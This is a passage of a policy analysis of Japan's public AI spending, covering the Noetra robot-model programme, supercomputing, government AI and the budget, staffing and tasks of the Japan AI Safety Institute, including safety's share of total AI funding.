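| Model for robots and machines (Noetra) | – | – | 387.3 |
| METI's other AI development, including GENIAC | part of 161.7 | part of 153.7 | not listed |
| Shared supercomputing, including Fugaku | 18.1 | 46.0 | 17.7 |
| AI for Science | – | 37.0 | not listed |
| AI models for scientific research | 2.5 | not listed | 2.5 |
| Automated and remote laboratories | – | 4.2 | not listed |
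| Beyond 5G networks | 15.0 | 23.9 | 11.5 |
| Government AI (Gennai) | – | 4.4 | not listed |

Funding changed little for programmes listed with their own amounts in both initial budgets, except for a 3.5 billion yen cut to network research. The largest change is that the Post-5G programme is missing from the fiscal 2026 initial AI list. In fiscal 2025 it was to pay for better computing facilities and a financial AI model. In fiscal 2026 nearly all of its initial money was for Rapidus, and METI funded GENIAC from the supplementary budget instead. Items with published amounts account for all but 17.6 billion yen of the "create AI" heading, so the fiscal 2026 count could include at most that much Post-5G money.

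The supplementary budget more than made up for the 81.5 billion yen fall in AI funding in the initial budget, with an AI total 272.7 billion yen higher than a year earlier. Even without Noetra, the latest supplementary and initial budgets together contain 553.4 billion yen for AI, 53% more than the previous pair, so the government did not pay for Noetra by cutting the rest of its AI spending. Some of the increase is for new programmes such as AI for Science, so not all of the supplementary budget is money moved from elsewhere.

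### Supercomputers, science and data centres

Japan's publicly funded researchers share their largest computers through the High Performance Computing Infrastructure (HPCI), a network that includes Fugaku, the national supercomputer in Kobe. The education and science ministry received about 63.7 billion yen for HPCI, with 46.0 billion in the supplementary budget and about 17.7 billion in the initial budget that followed. Nearly three quarters of the money came from the supplementary budget.

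Part of this money is for Fugaku's successor, but the amount is hard to isolate. The fiscal 2025 initial budget has a single entry of 18.1 billion yen for running Fugaku and HPCI and developing the next machine, and the later lists don't separate the successor either. These computers also do a lot of work unrelated to AI, such as conventional simulations. The Cabinet Office's AI tally lists a specific amount for HPCI, so it probably overstates how much of that money goes to AI.

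The supplementary budget gave 37.0 billion yen to the same ministry's new AI for Science programme, which aims to change how researchers work by using AI. It also gave 4.2 billion yen to a related programme for large automated laboratories, including some that scientists can use remotely. The fiscal 2026 initial budget lists neither programme, but it includes about 2.5 billion yen to develop and share AI models for scientific research. A supplementary budget is an awkward way to pay for this work because researchers need money for staff and computing every year.

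Support for private data centres is the hardest part of public compute funding to quantify. In the fiscal 2025 initial budget, METI's money for improving computing facilities was an unspecified part of the 161.7 billion yen for Post-5G research. IPA also guarantees loans for AI servers.

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) has kept its plan for regional data centres among its priorities for fiscal 2027. Its *総務省重点施策2027* proposes planning the centres together with power supplies and communications networks, and developing AI systems specialised for telecommunications. Those systems may overlap with the Cabinet Office's request for "vertical AI".

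No separate fiscal 2027 requests have appeared for GENIAC, HPCI, AI for Science or Gennai. All four received most or all of their latest identifiable funding from a supplementary budget. If ministries follow Prime Minister Takaichi's instruction to put permanent programmes in the initial budget, the four programmes' initial budgets should rise even if their total funding stays the same.

### AI in government

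Gennai, the in-house AI system that the Digital Agency provides to officials, costs far less than the Noetra programme. The Cabinet Office lists 4.4 billion yen for "Government AI" in the supplementary budget, or 44,000 yen for each of the 100,000 officials who were due to get access. Noetra received 88 times that total in a single year.

The Digital Agency argues that a shrinking population will leave public services short of workers, and that the state has to use AI itself if it wants companies to invest in the technology. It expects Gennai to help officials gather and summarise evidence, analyse data and draft policy documents. The target of 100,000 counts officials with access, whether or not they use the system, so meeting it wouldn't show whether the 4.4 billion yen saved any work.

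Other government uses receive smaller amounts. The supplementary budget included 260 million yen for a police system to analyse information about loosely organised criminal groups. The fiscal 2026 initial budget includes about 800 million yen for trials of AI at public job centres and 700 million for container terminals.

Defence research is much larger. It includes 6.8 billion yen for uncrewed combat vehicles, 3.8 billion for research into faster decision-making, and 0.2 billion for off-road vehicles that work with drones. These projects total 10.8 billion yen, a quarter of what the Cabinet Office counts under "use AI" in the fiscal 2026 initial budget. In the previous year's list, a 10.0 billion yen prototype for a combat-support drone came under research and development. The change makes spending on AI adoption look larger, although prototype weapons have little to do with getting offices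 and companies to use AI.

### The argument over domestic models

Supporters of domestic models worry most about dependence. NEDO argues that if Japanese developers build on foreign models, foreign companies' business strategies and their home countries' energy situations will determine how much power AI uses in Japan. It also wants factories to have a model they can trust with their data and rely on in the future. Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, said at the launch event that he wanted to offer the world a "third option" besides American and Chinese AI. He has also called the company a "last chance" for Japan (Stan, 2026, *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan*).

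The government thinks Japan's advantage lies in its industrial data. *日本政府聯手44企業發展實體AI 盼藉製造數據優勢突圍* (吳, 2026) reports that Takaichi and METI Minister Ryosei Akazawa both stressed the value of data from factories and other workplaces, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called it a national treasure. Huang isn't neutral, since his company will supply the 27,500 GPUs. But the point is reasonable, because records of how machines wear out or how skilled workers handle parts are scarce on the web, so foreign laboratories can't simply collect them there.

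Manufacturers with good data don't necessarily need a Japanese foundation model, though, because they can download a foreign open model and train it on their own servers without sending their data abroad. The main reason to fund a domestic model is therefore that foreign developers might stop releasing good open models, or their governments might restrict access. Noetra offers only partial protection against this, because export controls could also cut off the Nvidia chips it needs.

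Language is a weaker reason for this programme. Shoji Watanabe, who has worked on AI policy at the Cabinet Office, said in a September 2025 talk that regions need AI trained on their own languages, cultures and customs, but he also saw potential in small models that perform well. GENIAC already supports specialised Japanese models at a much lower cost per project.

Watanabe also thought Japan would struggle to compete on scale in general-purpose models. The Cabinet Office and METI argued in February 2026 that success would come to depend less on training on huge amounts of web data and more on combining workplace data with machines and local expertise. If they are right, Japan has a better chance. But the Noetra plan still relies on scale, with a very large model and tens of thousands of GPUs. More of the money could have gone on collecting data and testing robots, where the government thinks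 Japan is strongest.

In *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), the ruling Liberal Democratic Party's digital policy group called for a shift from "sovereign AI" to "AI sovereignty". The new phrase emphasizes Japan's control over the AI it uses, which needn't mean building every model at home.

Choosing a single consortium has risks. NEDO's own basic plan warns that progress may be limited if one company, or even Japanese companies alone, do the research. AIST's work with foreign universities is meant to reduce that risk, but it doesn't provide a competing model. Watanabe listed the failure of "selection and concentration", a common Japanese term for focusing resources on a few chosen areas, among the causes of Japan's lag in AI. There is still a good argument for forming one team and buying one large computer, because Japan has few engineers who have trained very large models.

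NEDO's reviewers can recommend ending the project if Noetra's models fall behind. The government would then have no second developer ready to take over, and it might already have spent much of the money on computers for Noetra.

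## Money for AI safety, and its share of the total

The Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI), which had 31 staff in April 2026, does most of the government's work on AI safety. Its largest funding so far is a share of 8.8 billion yen in the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget. The Cabinet Office's AI list for the fiscal 2026 initial budget doesn't name the institute.

### What AISI does

The government founded AISI in February 2024 and placed its secretariat in IPA, the agency that also invests in Rapidus, according to AISI Japan's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026). AISI studies how to test AI systems for safety and writes guidance for companies. Its main publications include a guide to what evaluators should check and a guide to red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It also works with similar institutes abroad and leads work on joint testing in an international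 network of AI safety institutes.

The Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a set of slides from April, says that AISI could not build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations. It relied on results from national research institutes, whose work it could not direct, and had recently begun paying private companies. The National Institute of Informatics made a dataset for improving the safety of Japanese-language models, which AISI then gave to other countries under its own name. NEC and other contractors built a tool that automatically checks models for harmful output. Nobody at AISI was checking models for hidden backdoors, deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer users' opinions. The Cabinet Office blamed a lack of staff and money, which had limited AISI to producing guides for companies.

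### AISI's budget and staff

AISI received 380 million yen in the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget. According to the Cabinet Office, the fiscal 2025 initial budget included 600 million yen for AI safety and security as a whole, with AISI as the central body. AISI's costs probably exceeded its budget, because some of its 31 staff also hold posts at IPA or the research institute RIKEN.

The April slides list 8.8 billion yen for AISI's expansion, about a quarter of the 34.1 billion yen allocation in the AI tally and 23 times the previous year's supplementary funding. The money also pays for research on the safety of robots that work alongside people, which AISI is commissioning from AIST, Noetra's research partner. The Cabinet Office (2025) listed AISI's expansion and robot safety as separate projects in the November 2025 economic package, but the split between them is unpublished.

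If all 8.8 billion yen went to AISI, it would come to about 280 million yen for each member of staff, so most of the money will have to go to outside organisations. METI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026) describes how this works for AISI's part. The Cabinet Office transfers the money to METI, METI adds it to IPA's operating grant, and IPA hires companies to do much of the work. The targets are:

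- one guide to developing and using AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own
- one tool for assessing the particular risks of such systems
- three datasets for training and evaluating models
- one evaluation program
- a scheme for certifying AI systems

These targets would be useful, but they are mostly counts of products, and AISI could meet nearly all of them without testing a leading model itself.

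On 19 December 2025 Prime Minister Takaichi called for AISI to have about 200 staff, as in Britain. On the same day the Liberal Democratic Party's AI and web3 subcommittee called for 60 as a first step. The April roadmap sets targets of 60 in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, about half the number Takaichi called for.

The Cabinet Office was trying to arrange for ministries to lend AISI 13 officials by about July 2026, for one or two years each. They would bring the staff from 31 to 44, leaving 16 people to recruit. Three of the 13 would do administration and three would work on security.

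The second Basic Plan, adopted in July, promises to expand AISI's staff but sets no number or budget. It also gives the institute more work, including evaluating the cybersecurity abilities of AI models. No staff count has appeared since April, so it is unclear whether AISI is close to 60 staff.

### Why one-off money is a problem

Like the AI for Science programme, AISI has continuing staff costs, and it can't promise anyone a job for longer than its funding lasts. The Cabinet Office planned to transfer the 8.8 billion yen to METI on 30 January 2026, and METI's work schedule ends in March 2027. That left 14 months to hire people, sign contracts and produce results.

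The problem is worse for an institute that must compete with AI companies for staff. METI and IPA have been revising their rules so that AISI can pay more than the civil service does, according to the Cabinet Office's *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*. Higher pay requires a regular budget. For example, 200 staff at 20 million yen each per year would cost 4 billion yen annually, nearly four times the amount under the trustworthiness heading in the fiscal 2026 initial budget.

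The LDP subcommittee wanted the Cabinet Office and METI to give AISI a stable operating grant. It also wanted the Cabinet Office to share formal responsibility for the institute with METI, which requires a change in the law. In April the Cabinet Office said it needed to look into both ideas by the end of spring, but the second Basic Plan's commitments on AISI mention neither.

### The other items under trustworthiness

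The Cabinet Office's lists for the fiscal 2026 request, the initial budget and the supplementary budget show where the rest of the money went.

| Item (billion yen) | Fiscal 2026 request | Fiscal 2026 initial | Fiscal 2025 supplementary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, with robot safety in the supplementary budget | 0.68 | not listed | 8.8 |
| Research on transparent and reliable generative models | 2.79 | about 0.8 | 4.69 |
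| Technology against false information online | part of 1.5 | not listed | part of 2.4 |
| AI rules, technology and training in ASEAN countries | not listed | not listed | part of 8.05 |
| Hiroshima AI Process | part of 0.3 | not listed | 0.04 |
| Surveys under the AI Promotion Act | 0.5 | about 0.1 | not listed |

The August request put 3.6 billion yen under "ensuring appropriateness", which covered only the first three rows. The surveys and the Hiroshima AI Process came under other headings, so the actual cut in the initial budget was larger than the fall from 3.6 billion to 1.1 billion yen. The supplementary budget more than offset this cut. AISI and its partners had requested 0.68 billion yen to help secure AI agents, and METI's January plan describes the larger expansion as work brought forward. Transparency research received about 5.5 billion yen across the two budgets, nearly twice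 the request.

If the two "part of" entries are counted in full, the supplementary items in the table add up to 23.98 billion yen, which rounds to the official 24.0 billion. The Cabinet Office therefore seems to have counted both programmes in full, despite its usual rule for such entries.

This matters most for the ASEAN item. The MIC lists the same amount, 8.05 billion yen, for a programme to help Japanese companies sell undersea cables, 5G equipment and optical networks abroad. If the ASEAN work is part of that programme, up to a third of the money for trustworthy AI is partly for promoting exports. Helping other countries write AI rules may make AI safer there, but the amount spent on that is unknown.

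The work on false information deals mainly with how people use AI. It includes tools for detecting fabricated images, video and sound, and for proving where content came from. These can reduce the harm from deepfakes but don't make the models safer. The Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched in 2023 when it chaired the G7, produced international principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. It is closer to AI safety, but its funding pays for diplomacy. The surveys under the Act include research into how AI violates people's rights, which could support either new rules or better guidance.

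AISI, robot safety and transparency research are the items that most directly concern the safety of AI systems. Together they received 13.5 billion yen in the supplementary budget, a little over half of the money under the heading, and about 0.8 billion yen in the initial budget.

### Safety's share of AI spending

The share depends heavily on which budget and which items are included.

| What counts as safety | Calculation (billion yen) | Share |
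|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness heading, fiscal 2026 initial | 1.1 ÷ 502.7 | 0.2% |
| Trustworthiness heading, fiscal 2025 supplementary | 24.0 ÷ 438.0 | 5.5% |
| Trustworthiness heading, both budgets | 25.1 ÷ 940.7 | 2.7% |
| Only work on the safety of AI systems | 14.3 ÷ 940.7 | 1.5% |
| Whole heading plus MIC's evaluation platform | 63.4 ÷ 940.7 | 6.7% |
| Whole heading, with chip money added to the total | 25.1 ÷ about 1,900 | 1.3% |

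The fairest starting point for AI safety's share of the total is the combined figure of 2.7%, which includes the supplementary budget. The 0.2% figure leaves that budget out, so it is misleading on its own. Without Noetra, the combined share would be 4.5%.

The total for AI safety depends most on whether MIC's evaluation platform is counted. The supplementary budget gave the platform and related data work 38.3 billion yen, more than the whole trustworthiness heading, but the Cabinet Office filed it under "create AI". The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a state research body, is building the platform to test generative models. It is meant to cover many criteria and unfamiliar situations, with tests that can change as the models do, because a fixed set of questions soon goes out of date. MIC plans to link this work with AISI's.

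The same money also pays for Japanese training data, and NICT will use the test results to generate artificial data for improving models. MIC intends to connect this to METI's model programme. The 38.3 billion yen therefore funds both safety work and model development, but no breakdown is public. If the Cabinet Office had put all of it under trustworthiness, that heading's share of the supplementary budget would have been 14.2% instead of 5.5%.

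"Create AI" also includes a project to develop safety tests for self-driving cars controlled by a single AI model from sensors to steering. Its cost is unpublished, but its funding comes from the same 34.1 billion yen allocation as AISI's. It shares the remaining 25.3 billion yen with several unrelated projects. Even if car safety received all of that, adding it and the evaluation platform to the whole trustworthiness heading would bring the share to only 9.4%.

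Chip spending lowers safety's share of the total. Adding the framework's last two budgets to the tally, and counting the roughly 530 billion yen that appears in both only once, gives about 1.9 trillion yen. Chip factories raise few of the safety questions that AISI studies, so the 1.3% figure is more useful for comparing the government's priorities than for judging whether it spends enough on testing AI.

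### The argument over the split

The government presents AI promotion and safety as compatible. One of the second Basic Plan's four principles is to promote innovation while reducing risks. METI argues that companies may hold back from using AI if Japan can't respond to incidents whose causes are hard to trace, and it presents AISI's expansion as a way to increase private investment. AISI's director, Akiko Murakami, describes its purpose in *JAI-Trust* (2026) as supplying the information and technology for trustworthy AI, so that Japan becomes the easiest country in which to develop and use it.

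This argument is partly right, because a hospital is more likely to buy an AI system that someone has tested properly, and the developer can use the same benchmark to improve it. But the argument favours safety work that customers want. Checking whether a model has backdoors or can help make biological weapons may do little for sales. AISI was not checking for backdoors in April, though its roadmap includes later tests of whether models can help make chemical and biological weapons.

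The LDP subcommittee wants AISI to become a body that the world's AI developers ask to test their most advanced models before release. AISI would need much more technical capacity to do this. It signed a cooperation agreement with the American developer Anthropic in October 2025, but the agreement covers sharing information, developing evaluation tools and exchanging views on the technology. Members of a government working group and other participants in the Cabinet Office's consultations advised AISI to set priorities that fit its resources and timetable.

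The Cabinet Office calls AISI's staff and budget overwhelmingly small compared with those of its British and American counterparts. It puts the UK AI Security Institute at more than 200 staff, about 90 of them specialists, with initial funding of 100 million pounds (about 20 billion yen). The American centre had about 30 staff and 10 million dollars (about 1.5 billion yen) in 2024. The British figure is start-up funding and the American one is old, so neither is a reliable guide to current annual budgets. With about as many staff as AISI, the American centre had agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, which suggests that size isn't all that matters.

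A low share for safety may also be reasonable because testing a model usually takes much less computing power than training it. Noetra's evaluators, for example, will need far fewer GPUs than Noetra. Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* argues that up to 100 million dollars a year for Australia's institute would be trivial in a national budget of 735 billion. The full 100 million would be 0.014% of that budget. AISI and robot safety together received the equivalent of 0.007% of Japan's fiscal 2026 initial budget.

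If safety testing is cheap, leaving AISI without a regular budget is harder to justify. Some of it is expensive, such as MIC's platform, at 38.3 billion yen. Safety's share of the total matters less than whether AISI can test the models that Japanese people and companies use. In April, the Cabinet Office said it could not.

### The fiscal 2027 requests

MIC has requested 45.98 billion yen for the evaluation platform and related data work in fiscal 2027, 20% more than the supplementary budget provided. The whole amount is in Takaichi's new investment category. MIC lists no money for the programme in the fiscal 2026 initial budget, so the request would also move it from supplementary to initial funding.

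The ministry is also requesting 5.2 billion yen for work on false information, which now includes training specialists and helping public bodies prepare. It is requesting 370 million yen, up from 280 million, for the Hiroshima AI Process and related work. This would pay for a meeting of the countries that support the process and for training officials from developing countries. The budget for updating and publicising the government's AI guidelines for businesses would stay at 45 million yen.

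AISI's own funding is much less clear. The Cabinet Office doesn't name the institute in its AI items, although its "vertical AI" request includes safety evaluation. AISI could receive some of that money, or METI could fund it through IPA's operating grant. If neither happens and Finance Minister Katayama keeps AI out of the next supplementary budget, AISI could reach the end of its current programme in March 2027 with more staff and no money to replace the 8.8 billion yen.
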